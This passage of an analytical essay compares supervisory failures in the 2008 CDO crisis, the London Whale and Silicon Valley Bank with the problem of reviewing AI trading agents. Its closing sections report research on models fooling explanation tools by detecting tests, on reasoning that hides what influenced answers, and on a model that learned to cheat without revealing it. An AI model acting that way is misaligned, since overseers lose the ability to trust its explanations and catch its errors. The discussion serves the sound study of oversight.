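An investor might think the new senior tranche was about a third as risky as one of the loans, but it would be riskier than the loans were supposed to be.

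Most mortgage CDOs were a second stage of securitization. Banks first pooled thousands of mortgages and sold bonds in tranches rated from AAA down to BBB and below. A CDO then bought the lower tranches of about a hundred of these bonds and sold tranches of its own. Banks put many of the lower CDO tranches into other CDOs.

### How small mistakes became large losses

Mistakes grow faster in pools of realistic size. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and divided every pool into three tranches. The middle tranche absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent of the pool. It was rated BBB minus, the lowest investment grade. They then combined all 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way. The middle tranche of the new pool was rated AAA.

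In the model, raising the correlation between bonds in the same pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff of the new AAA tranche by 25 per cent. Raising the default rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent instead lowered the tranche's rating to BBB minus. At a default rate of 10 per cent, it lost half of its expected payoff, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01 per cent. An analyst's error about the bonds could therefore have almost no consequences in the first round but ruinous ones in the second.

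Large-scale subprime lending was also new, so analysts had little historical data from which to estimate default rates or correlations.

*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, identified 727 mortgage and similar CDOs, worth $641 billion, that banks issued between 1999 and 2007. It estimated that investors would have to write off $420 billion, or 65 per cent. For CDOs issued in 2007, the figure was 84 per cent. Even the senior AAA tranches lost an average of 55 per cent.

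Part of the reason is that the same bonds appeared in many different CDOs. A CDO could take on the risk of a mortgage bond without owning it by selling a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller receives a regular fee and pays out if the bond fails. Any number of CDOs could do this with the same bond. Cordell and colleagues found that about 5,500 BBB subprime bonds appeared in CDOs almost 37,000 times, so that $64 billion of bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets. The rating agencies judged one deal at a time, so they had little opportunity to notice the repetition.

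The margin for error was also small. Losses of 8 per cent on the mortgages would typically wipe out the BBB bonds and the CDOs that held little else. In early 2007, the consensus forecast was for losses of 3 to 5 per cent.

Cordell and colleagues argue that the data needed to foresee the CDO losses was available. They point out that investors could trace nearly every CDO back to individual mortgages, and call the information "public and, therefore, knowable". They are right, but the data was harder to use than this suggests. The researchers themselves needed commercial software and expert knowledge of it, and they had trouble establishing how much investors had already lost. Computer scientists have also proved that a rigged derivative can be hard to detect even for a buyer who can read all its terms. And the mortgage data got worse as lenders became less careful. Still, the basic weakness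 of these CDOs was not deliberately hidden, and someone could have found it by asking how far mortgage losses had to rise before the CDOs lost money.

### What the banks did not see

Nobody at the top of UBS, the largest Swiss bank, seems to have asked. UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and similar debts between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008. About half of the write-downs came from "super-senior" tranches, which rank above the other AAA tranches of a CDO. UBS held $50 billion of them when the crisis began.

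In April 2008, UBS explained the losses in a report to shareholders. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank blamed reliance on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on all but the worst days, and senior managers who did not demand proper assessments of risk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then the country's banking supervisor, confirmed the bank's findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) and concluded that UBS did not know the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

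The $50 billion was missing from UBS's reports for fairly simple reasons. The bank's models treated super-senior tranches as almost free of risk because of their AAA ratings, so key risk reports left them out. Reports to senior managers also left out positions that UBS had hedged, even when the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Suppose UBS held $1 billion of a tranche and had a hedge for the first 3 per cent. If the tranche lost 40 per cent of its value, the hedge would pay $30 million and UBS would lose $370 million on a position that its reports had shown as zero.

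People inside the bank had noticed parts of the problem. Internal auditors pointed out that losses could suddenly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO. A committee then asked for a detailed study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had started. The bank's own researchers gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA tranches to suffer.

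A bank in trouble has reasons to say that it did not know the risks it was taking. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the shareholder report was based on a report to the supervisor that UBS's own general counsel and internal auditors prepared with help from outside lawyers and accountants. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission made its own inquiries and found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken excessive risks for a bonus. UBS kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which is hard to explain if its managers thought the tranches were dangerous.

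Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, also trusted the ratings. He told investigators that $40 billion of AAA paper on a balance sheet of $2 trillion "would not in any way have excited my attention", HousingWire reports. In October 2007, Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure, while a presentation to its board put the figure at $55 billion. The difference consisted of super-senior tranches and promises to support CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, wrote to Citigroup's lawyers asking them to explain the gap (FCIC, 2010). Citigroup later paid $75 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors. By autumn 2007 at the latest, then, some people at Citigroup knew that its exposure was much larger than the figure it had given the public.

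The insurer AIG misunderstood a different risk. It had sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches, in effect insuring them, and it estimated from its models that the tranches would almost never default. But under many of the contracts, AIG also had to hand over cash as collateral if the market price of a tranche fell or if a rating agency downgraded AIG. It could therefore run out of money before any tranche defaulted, and it nearly did in September 2008, when the Federal Reserve rescued it with a loan of $85 billion.

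According to *The Madness*, a chapter of the FCIC's report, AIG had become wary of subprime CDOs and slowed its sales of contracts on them well before that. Banks responded by keeping more of the super-senior risk themselves. AIG was still bound by the contracts it had already sold.

### What the supervisors did not see

The same chapter contains the most direct evidence about how supervisors thought. Supervisors recognised well before the crisis that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. Their guidance on complex structured products left out mortgage securities and CDOs because they considered the risks of those products fairly straightforward.

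Supervisors had plenty of staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 50 examiners working inside Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, and could call on 40 economists and mathematicians with doctorates. *OCC Supervision of Citibank* (OCC 2010), which the agency prepared for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes what the examiners missed.

Some of Citigroup's CDOs raised money by selling commercial paper, a type of short-term debt that investors keep renewing. Citibank promised to provide the money if investors stopped renewing it, a promise known as a liquidity put. Citibank would therefore take back the super-senior risk in a crisis, when it would least want it. The OCC saw the puts as low-risk because the ratings were high and the puts resembled the support that banks routinely gave to other kinds of investment vehicle. In August 2007, investors stopped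 renewing, and Citibank had to take on $25 billion.

The OCC adds that it had little power to examine the Citigroup companies that built these CDOs, since they belonged to the parent company, not the bank. This is true, though an agency that had missed $25 billion would also want to emphasise it. But the puts were Citibank's own promises, so the OCC could have asked Citibank what backed them.

AIG's supervisor had less of an excuse, because it had the power to act but misjudged the risk. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency for savings banks, oversaw the whole AIG group because AIG owned one. In March 2009 the agency's acting director told the Senate that the OTS had focused too narrowly on the credit quality of what AIG was insuring, and should have made AIG stop selling the swaps earlier.

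By mid-August 2008, Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, understood the risks at AIG. The FCIC reports that he listed six concerns, including demands for collateral on the swaps and contract terms that would require more collateral if AIG's rating fell. But the New York Fed did not supervise AIG, and he made the list only about a month before the rescue.

### Rating agencies that overruled their own models

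Supervisors and bankers relied on AAA ratings, so it matters whether the agencies that gave them were mistaken or knew better.

In 2008, SEC staff examined the three largest credit rating agencies and found that they had been overwhelmed by a large rise since 2002 in the number and complexity of deals. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that the number of staff rating CDOs at two agencies did not keep pace with the work, and that two agencies issued some ratings before resolving problems their analysts had raised. One analyst wrote, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now" (*Rating agencies conflicts of interests revealed in SEC report*). The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that agencies without enough staff "often cut corners" (quoted in Langton, 2008, *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies’ disclosure to investors*).

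Some of the failure before 2008 was a failure to understand. Coval and colleagues describe a telephone call in March 2007 in which an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch about its mortgage model. Fitch's staff said that the model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long time.

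But the staff on that call knew about the weakness and answered the question when asked. In an email that the SEC published, an analyst at another agency complained that the model missed half the risk of a deal, and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

The few banks that created the CDOs also paid for the ratings. According to CFO, 11 banks arranged 92 per cent of the 368 mortgage CDOs that the SEC reviewed. A rating agency that was too strict with one of these banks could lose a lot of business. By 2006, Moody's was earning 44 per cent of its revenue from structured products such as CDOs.

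Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with what one leading agency's own model implied, and found a pattern that is difficult to blame on a bad model. The agency often let banks sell more of a pool as AAA than the model allowed, for example 80 per cent instead of 70. It made larger upward adjustments where the model had allowed less AAA debt, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

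They also found that before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA tranches met only the agency's less demanding standard for AA. If the agency had followed its own model and standards, these tranches would have been rated BBB on average and been worth about 20 per cent less.

Analysts can know things that a model leaves out, so an agency might have good reasons to depart from its model. But good judgement should not systematically favour the deals that need the most help, or predict worse downgrades. This pattern looks much more like a business decision than a failure to understand CDOs. The model itself was too optimistic, though, so following it would have reduced the losses without preventing them.

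### Investors who saw it coming

A few outside investors worked out what was wrong with CDOs. Paulson & Co., a hedge fund, realised that each mortgage bond already contained loans from California, Florida, New York and elsewhere. Combining many of these bonds therefore added little diversification, although the ratings assumed otherwise. Michael Burry, who ran a smaller fund, read up on mortgages with low initial rates and concluded that many borrowers would be in trouble when the rates rose two years later. Both bought credit default swaps that would pay them if the mortgage bonds failed. The principals of another small firm, Cornwall Capital, told the FCIC that they had warned the SEC about the ratings.

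Pimco, one of the largest bond investors, stopped managing new CDOs. Even an investment bank, Lehman Brothers, published a warning in April 2005, calculating that new BBB subprime bonds could face downgrades if house price growth slowed to 5 per cent.

These investors show that people could understand CDOs before the crisis, but not how many did. They are famous because they were right, and people who bet against house prices in 2003 and lost are not remembered in the same way. The famous investors also had an easier task than a supervisor. Burry only had to know that the bonds were overpriced, whereas a supervisor had to know which banks held them and how much those banks would lose.

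Some of the investors also made the CDOs harder to judge. Magnetar, a hedge fund, bought the riskiest part of a CDO called Norma, helped choose its assets and bet against other parts of it. Magnetar could therefore gain if the assets were bad, although investors had traditionally assumed that whoever bought the riskiest part had the best reason to check them. A reviewer could not have learned about Magnetar's bets from a full list of the bonds in the pool.

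If bankers had generally understood the CDOs they were selling, they would probably have sold all of them. Cordell and colleagues tested this by comparing the results of CDOs from 17 large banks, adjusting for differences between the deals. CDOs from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS did worst, and all four banks lost heavily on CDOs themselves, often on senior tranches they had kept. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank bet against mortgages, but their CDOs were not significantly worse than those of smaller banks.

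This is good evidence that the banks as a whole did not understand the danger. It is weaker evidence about the people on the trading desks, who could collect a bonus this year for a risk that would hurt the bank three years later. The capital rules gave them another reason not to look too closely. According to Coval and colleagues, a bank needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities, so a AAA tranche that paid slightly more than a AAA company bond was very attractive. Miller argues in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* that regulation may have helped the CDO market grow.

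### Supervisors who knew but did not press

The New York Fed, which supervised Citigroup as a whole, had an early clue. In the autumn of 2005, its examiners spent three weeks reviewing how Citibank measured risk in its European structured credit business (Sexton, 2005, in *Citibank European Structured Credit Derivatives*). They noted that a new method for valuing CDO tranches did not capture super-senior tranches well (New York Fed, 2005, *Citibank London Correlation Book*). Two years later, super-senior tranches caused some of Citigroup's largest losses.

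The remark is limited evidence, because it is a single sentence about one method and the trades were probably mostly linked to corporate debt rather than mortgages. But it shows that examiners could find a technical weakness in a model for complex products. Finding that weakness did not lead anyone to ask how many super-senior tranches the rest of the group might acquire.

In the late spring of 2009, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate what had gone wrong in supervision (Beim's Senate testimony, 2014). Beim's team found that a number of people at the New York Fed thought supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and were therefore less forceful in finding problems and following up on them. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", meaning that the bank's examiners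 had begun to take the bank's side. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused (PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014).

Examiners depended on good relations with bankers to get information, and many believed avoiding confrontation would help. They were also reluctant to press banks to change, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Beim later called the New York Fed "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks" (Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture*). The Federal Reserve drew similar criticism after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

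Beim's evidence consists largely of what people said after the crisis, when it is tempting to claim to have known better. It also concerns the New York Fed in general, not CDOs specifically. And deference can come partly from a lack of understanding, because an examiner who cannot follow a bank's model is in a weak position to insist that it is wrong, and may find it easier to trust the bank.

Banks' own risk managers had the same problem. The OCC (2008) wrote to Citigroup in February 2008 that the bank had shifted its focus from risk and compliance to expansion after the OCC and other agencies lifted earlier restrictions. The bank's independent risk managers had approved raising one limit on risky corporate lending from $8 billion to $20 billion, although they knew that lending standards were getting worse. The OCC also wrote that risk management "had insufficient authority" (CJR's *Bloomberg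 Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011)). In the terms of the 2011 model risk guidance, Citigroup's reviewers had the competence to see the problem with the loans but lacked the influence to stop the lending.

### What each supervisor knew and could do

| Supervisor | Firm | What it knew before the crisis | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Citibank | Weak control of complex trading in 2005; high risk in London in early 2007; how serious the liquidity puts were only in August 2007 | Strong over the bank, weak over the companies that built most of the CDOs |
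| New York Fed | Citigroup | A weakness in how one business valued super-senior tranches, in 2005 | Over the whole group, but it had to rely on the SEC for much of the broker's supervision |
| Swiss Federal Banking Commission | UBS | Not the size of the risk until UBS discovered it | Over the whole bank |
| OTS | AIG | That AIG sold the swaps, but not how they could drain its cash | Over the whole group |
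| SEC | Rating agencies | At least one outside warning | No regular power to examine them until 2007, and none to dictate their methods |

The supervisors of UBS and AIG failed mainly because they lacked understanding. They had the power to act and no obvious reason to hold back. The SEC lacked power over the rating agencies for most of the boom. The New York Fed's problem seems to have been closer to a lack of will. At Citibank the causes were mixed, because the OCC underestimated the puts but also could not properly examine the business behind them.

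The OCC's record at Citibank also includes a success, though it did not last. In 2005, the OCC strongly criticised how the bank managed its complex credit trading, and Citibank cut back the trading and replaced the managers. The supervisor understood the problem, had authority over the business and was willing to use it. But by early 2007, when the OCC examined the London desk again, the desk had built up a large exposure to subprime mortgages.

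The London exposure also illustrates how a cap on one desk can move risk elsewhere if nobody adds up the total. The London desk reportedly expanded after Citigroup capped its CDO business in New York.

At UBS, however, a simple limit would probably have prevented much of the loss, and it would not have required anyone to understand correlation. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission noted that most business lines had no ceiling on the face value of these positions, and thought that a ceiling would have made up for the faulty risk measures. If UBS had capped its super-senior tranches at $10 billion instead of holding $50 billion, and had lost the same share of their value, it would have written down about $4.3 billion on them instead of $21.7 billion. UBS had discussed limits on its overall balance sheet since 2005 but did not impose hard ones until the middle of 2007.

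### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

CDOs and AI agents are most alike in that reviewing each one separately can miss what they have in common. The rating agencies judged CDOs one at a time, although many CDOs depended on the same bonds. Similarly, each of the twelve funds could approve its own agent without knowing that the other funds' agents ran on the same language model.

UBS also relied on AAA ratings much as most firms in the British survey rely on their suppliers' assurances about AI. Both the rating agencies and the AI suppliers have something to sell. The OCC found that Citigroup's CDOs came from companies it could not freely examine. Similarly, a supervisor who examines a fund's agent may find that the language model belongs to a company outside its authority.

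But a CDO's terms were written in a long contract, which set out which tranche got paid first, which assets the manager could buy and what happened when losses rose. What someone learned by studying that contract for three months in 2005 would still be largely true in 2007. An AI agent's instructions do not determine its behavior in the same way, because the same instructions can produce a different strategy the next day or after the supplier updates the model.

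Many CDOs could change too, because their managers could replace the assets for up to five years. Cordell and colleagues point out that this allowed older CDOs to take on the much worse mortgages of 2006 and 2007. But the contract limited what the manager could buy, and regular reports listed what was in the pool. An AI agent could also make as many changes in a night as a CDO's manager made in a year.

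Outsiders are also less likely to find an agent's mistakes than they were to find the problems with CDOs. Burry could read about the mortgages behind a bond and use swaps to profit if he was right. People outside a fund can't read its agent's logs, and no market lets them bet that the agent will fail. If the fund's reviewers and its supervisor miss something, there may be no outside investor to write to the SEC about it, as Cornwall Capital did.

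In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than CDOs were. A supervisor can test an agent in a simulated market, whereas software could estimate a CDO's losses only if somebody had chosen the right assumptions about defaults and correlation. An agent that trades ordinary shares gets results within days, but a bad CDO could look healthy for years while house prices were rising. A fund can also switch an agent off and usually sell the shares it bought. UBS believed it could sell its $50 billion of super-senior tranches at short notice, but discovered in August 2007 that nobody wanted to buy them.

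## Whether independent reviewers can keep up with AI agents

Effective challenge depends on reviewers' competence, incentives and influence. AI agents make all three harder to maintain, but banks struggled to maintain them long before AI. Two of the best-documented failures of effective challenge involved a spreadsheet and a bond portfolio.

### Influence at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, traded credit default swaps on groups of companies. The portfolio's positions grew so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

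The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk, defined here as the daily loss the portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. In January 2012, the portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase while the office waited for a new risk model. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. Over the first quarter, they roughly tripled the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

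JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, explains how the model passed review. The man who built it had never built a value-at-risk model before and got less help than he asked for. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The investment office pressed the bank's independent Model Review Group to hurry. The inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers sped up, and thought they might have become more willing to overlook flaws. The reviewers approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, but the office never did.

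One of the flaws was in a formula for the change in a rate. The builder had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

- Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
- Actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The actual formula always gives half the result of the intended one. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 9.5 per cent and the actual one gives 4.8 per cent, so the market looks half as volatile as it is. The inquiry could not establish how much of the fall in reported risk came from this error. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

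A mathematician could have found this mistake in an afternoon. There were other warnings too. Another of the bank's models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it did lose, but a senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed it as "garbage". The office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months. The bank had told the OCC in January that the new model would cut the reported risk by 44 per cent, and the examiners did not ask why.

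JPMorgan had reasons to present the loss as a failure by middle-ranking staff, and the Senate subcommittee was more critical of senior managers. But both accounts describe reviewers with less power than the traders they reviewed. All this happened within a year of the 2011 guidance on effective challenge.

AI would help with only part of this problem. A current language model would very probably notice that a formula divides by a sum instead of an average, but it would have had no more power than the Model Review Group to delay the launch. Agents could also increase the pressure. A trading desk that wants a lower risk figure could have an agent write twenty new risk models overnight and submit the one that gives the lowest figure.

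A bank can protect its reviewers with a rule that does not rely on them to resist pressure. For example, it could run the old and new models side by side for six months and apply its limits to the higher of the two risk figures. Under that rule, the London traders would have gained nothing by rushing the review.

### Incentives and delay at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors have more formal power than a bank's own reviewers, but they can be slow to use it. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. After the bank collapsed, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of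 it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors rate SVB's management satisfactory |
| August 2021 | A larger supervisory team starts to examine whether SVB could meet withdrawals |
| November 2021 | The team issues six findings, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | It issues three more urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | It downgrades SVB's management |
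| November 2022 | It issues its first formal finding on interest rate risk |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's banking regulator closes SVB |

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, according to *Key Takeaways*, the summary of the Federal Reserve's review. They planned to downgrade the bank over these weaknesses, but it failed before they had finished. The Fed was also still finalising a memorandum of understanding with SVB, an informal enforcement action, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Fed had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022.

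SVB had also repeated part of JPMorgan's mistake. When its risk measures looked bad, it changed the assumptions behind them instead of reducing the risk.

The delay had a lot to do with incentives. From 2018 to 2021, the Fed expected its supervisors to collect more evidence before acting, and staff told the review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks (Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023)). Supervisors who acted early could expect an argument with the bank and questions from their superiors, and they could avoid both by waiting for another examination, at least until the bank failed.

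The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a later chapter of the review, describes how the new team found serious weaknesses in late 2021 but was reluctant to downgrade a bank that other supervisors had called satisfactory seven months earlier. The team got permission to postpone the rating while it gathered more support. Supervisors also treated SVB's good profits as partly making up for its poor controls.

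The review has its own weaknesses. Its writers had not supervised SVB, but they worked for the Fed, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they wrote with the benefit of hindsight and in less than seven weeks. Michael Barr, the Fed official who commissioned it, took office in 2022, so it was convenient for him to blame the policies of earlier years. But the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the office of the Fed's inspector general, separately found that supervision had not kept up as SVB grew and became more complex.

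SVB was easy to understand compared with AI agents, but two of its supervisors' habits would be especially dangerous with agents. One was to keep gathering evidence until the case was complete, which works only if the earlier evidence is still true by then. In a period as long as November 2021 to March 2023, a fund might change its agent's language model several times, and after each change it could argue that the old findings no longer applied. The other habit was to take comfort from profits. An agent that risks a rare but enormous loss, for example by selling insurance against a crash, can make money every month until the crash comes.

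Supervisors could have imposed temporary limits on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) while the bank fixed its problems. Temporary limits seem the better default for AI agents. The supervisor would cap an agent's positions as soon as it had a serious concern, and the firm would have to provide the evidence to get the cap lifted. Some harmless agents would earn less for a few months as a result.

### What firms told the Bank of England

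The Bank of England's February 2026 summary of its meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 reports that the firms' independent risk teams were cautious about AI and might be slowing its use. Participants disagreed about whether the teams were too cautious. They gave two possible reasons for the caution: a shortage of people who understand AI and a wish to be able to prove compliance to supervisors.

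Several participating firms said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but the firms thought this was no longer tenable, or no longer fully effective, for the most complex systems. They wanted risk teams to put more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. They also doubted that a person could stay "in the loop" as agents act.

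The meetings took place under a rule that hides who said what, and banks would save money if supervisors accepted lighter validation. But firms at the same meetings praised the existing British rules, which makes their complaint more believable, because firms that like a set of rules have little reason to invent a problem with following them. The supervisor, the PRA, had also already discussed AI and model risk with 21 firms that October, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

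A second group, the AI Consortium, was less sure that testing outputs would be enough. Its members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and they advise the Bank of England and the FCA. At its 9 February 2026 meeting, one member said that errors could become too numerous and varied to detect easily, and that firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time as well as its outputs (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)). Others expected human approval to come under more strain as agents moved from the back office to dealing with markets.

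For an agent that trades shares, both groups are partly right. If the pump-maker rule loses money, the fund can tell from the results without examining how the agent works. But if the agent misreads one statement in fifty and the profits on the other forty-nine hide the losses, only someone who checks the scoring step will find the fault before the fund invests ten times as much.

### How many strategies 100 people can review

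Even fully competent reviewers run out of time. Suppose a large firm has 100 reviewers who each work 220 days a year, and a proper review takes one person 20 days. Together they can complete 1,100 reviews a year. An agent that proposes 50 strategies a day produces 12,500 in 250 trading days. The firm would need about 1,136 reviewers to review every strategy from that one agent.

Ranking strategies by risk can save a lot of this work. Suppose the firm fully reviews only the riskiest 500, or 4 per cent, which takes 10,000 days. The same 100 people then have 12,000 days left for the other 12,000 strategies, or one day each, so they can just about keep up.

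The reviewers can't keep up with a second agent. Full reviews of the riskiest 4 per cent of the two agents' strategies would take 20,000 days, leaving about 40 minutes for each of the remaining 24,000. With three agents, the firm would run out of time before finishing the full reviews.

The ranking also has to be right. Suppose 200 of the first agent's 12,500 strategies are dangerous, a full review catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones it covers, and a one-day review catches 20 per cent.

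| How good the ranking is | Dangerous strategies that get a full review | Dangerous strategies that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Good (90% of them in the top group) | 180 | 34 |
| Mediocre (50%) | 100 | 90 |
| No better than chance (4%) | 8 | 154 |

These detection rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a light review detects much less than a full one. The reviewers do the same amount of work in all three cases, and a manager who counted completed reviews would see no difference.

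SVB is an example of a bad ranking. Supervisors had given it the top rating for its ability to meet withdrawals and thought the risk was low, so their guidelines called for only a light review. One examiner typically covered this risk along with interest rates and the bond portfolio. When the larger team examined it properly in 2021, they found basic weaknesses, some of which breached guidance for banks of every size. The low ranking had led to light reviews, which found little and so supported the low ranking. Thin staffing made this worse. Between 2016 and 2022, American banking assets grew by 37 per cent while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3 per cent, Insurance Journal reports.

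Reviewers only need to check the strategies that the firm uses, so the simplest solution is to limit that number. The 100 reviewers can fully review about four strategies per trading day, so the firm could let its agent propose any number but put only four a day into use. The reviewers would still need to know how the agent had chosen those four, because the best of 50 strategies can look good by luck. The firm would also have to keep to its limit while less scrupulous competitors used all 50.

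### What explanation tools can tell a reviewer

If firms want more reviews from the same people, each review has to get quicker. One kind of tool estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The best known, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to work out how to divide what players in a game gain by cooperating.

Suppose a model predicts a 5 per cent return on the pump-maker's shares because management's statement is cheerful and few analysts follow the company. It would predict 2 per cent with the cheerful tone alone, 1 per cent with the lack of analysts alone, and zero with neither. Adding tone first raises the prediction by 2 points, while adding it after the lack of analysts raises it by 4, from 1 to 5 per cent. The method averages the two and attributes 3 points to tone. The same calculation attributes 2 points to the lack of analysts, and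 together they add up to the predicted 5.

This breakdown is useful to a reviewer, who might be alarmed to find that 3 of the 5 points came from the day of the week. But with 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software has to estimate. It also has to decide what "without the cheerful tone" means, and tools that decide this differently can give different answers. The breakdown explains only the model's prediction, and a tone score can account for most of that prediction even if it has nothing to do with how the shares will move.

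A model can also fool such tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend purely from their race. The tools work by testing a program on slightly altered, made-up cases. This program was designed to recognise those cases and use a harmless input to answer them, so the explanations often pointed to that input instead of race. A trading agent that can detect when somebody is testing it could produce the same result, even if nobody at the firm intended it.

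Supervisors take tools for explaining AI models seriously but do not rely on them. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, concludes that complex AI models struggle to satisfy existing model risk rules, and that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. It suggests that authorities could accept less explainability from a better-performing model if the firm has adequate safeguards. It also suggests restricting models that calculate a bank's capital to certain kinds of risk, or setting a floor on their results. Under these proposals, banks could use models that nobody fully understands, but authorities would limit how much depends on them. This is close to Haldane's position on bank models, though the paper starts from the opposite direction.

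The BIS is also working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA on Project Noor, which aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to check for themselves how a firm's AI model reaches its results, and whether it is fair and robust. At present, supervisors mostly see the explanation that the firm chose to produce. An independent check would be an improvement for a credit model that the firm can hand over, but it would help less with an agent that runs on a rented language model.

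### Whether an agent's written reasoning is true

Unlike older models, language models can give an account of their reasoning in plain English. One member of the AI Consortium thought tracking this reasoning could help firms assess how decisions develop. A reviewer can read such an account much faster than code, but it is useful only if it accurately describes the model's reasoning.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent, and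 in the rest the models gave other reasons.

Both models are now old, and the questions were easy enough to answer without writing much down. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that models which reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor. Earlier that year, another OpenAI team found that reading a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than looking only at its actions. But when the team trained a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

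Reviewers should therefore use an agent's written reasoning more to raise suspicions than to dismiss them. If the log shows the agent planning to place orders it will cancel, the reviewer has reason to suspect manipulation. A log full of sensible remarks about pumps is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well, especially if the firm rewards reassuring explanations, because its agents will then probably write them.

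### People who approve by habit

People usually say yes when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of its requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved many harmless requests in a row is poorly prepared to notice a harmful one.

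In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be the more effective form of oversight for code, which a programmer can usually undo. It suits share trades less well, since the fund already owns the shares by the time anyone objects.

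Medicine provides better evidence on what happens when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors trained to use AI critically. Every doctor could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on their diagnoses, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, but the doctors followed some of the wrong advice even though they knew that AI makes mistakes.

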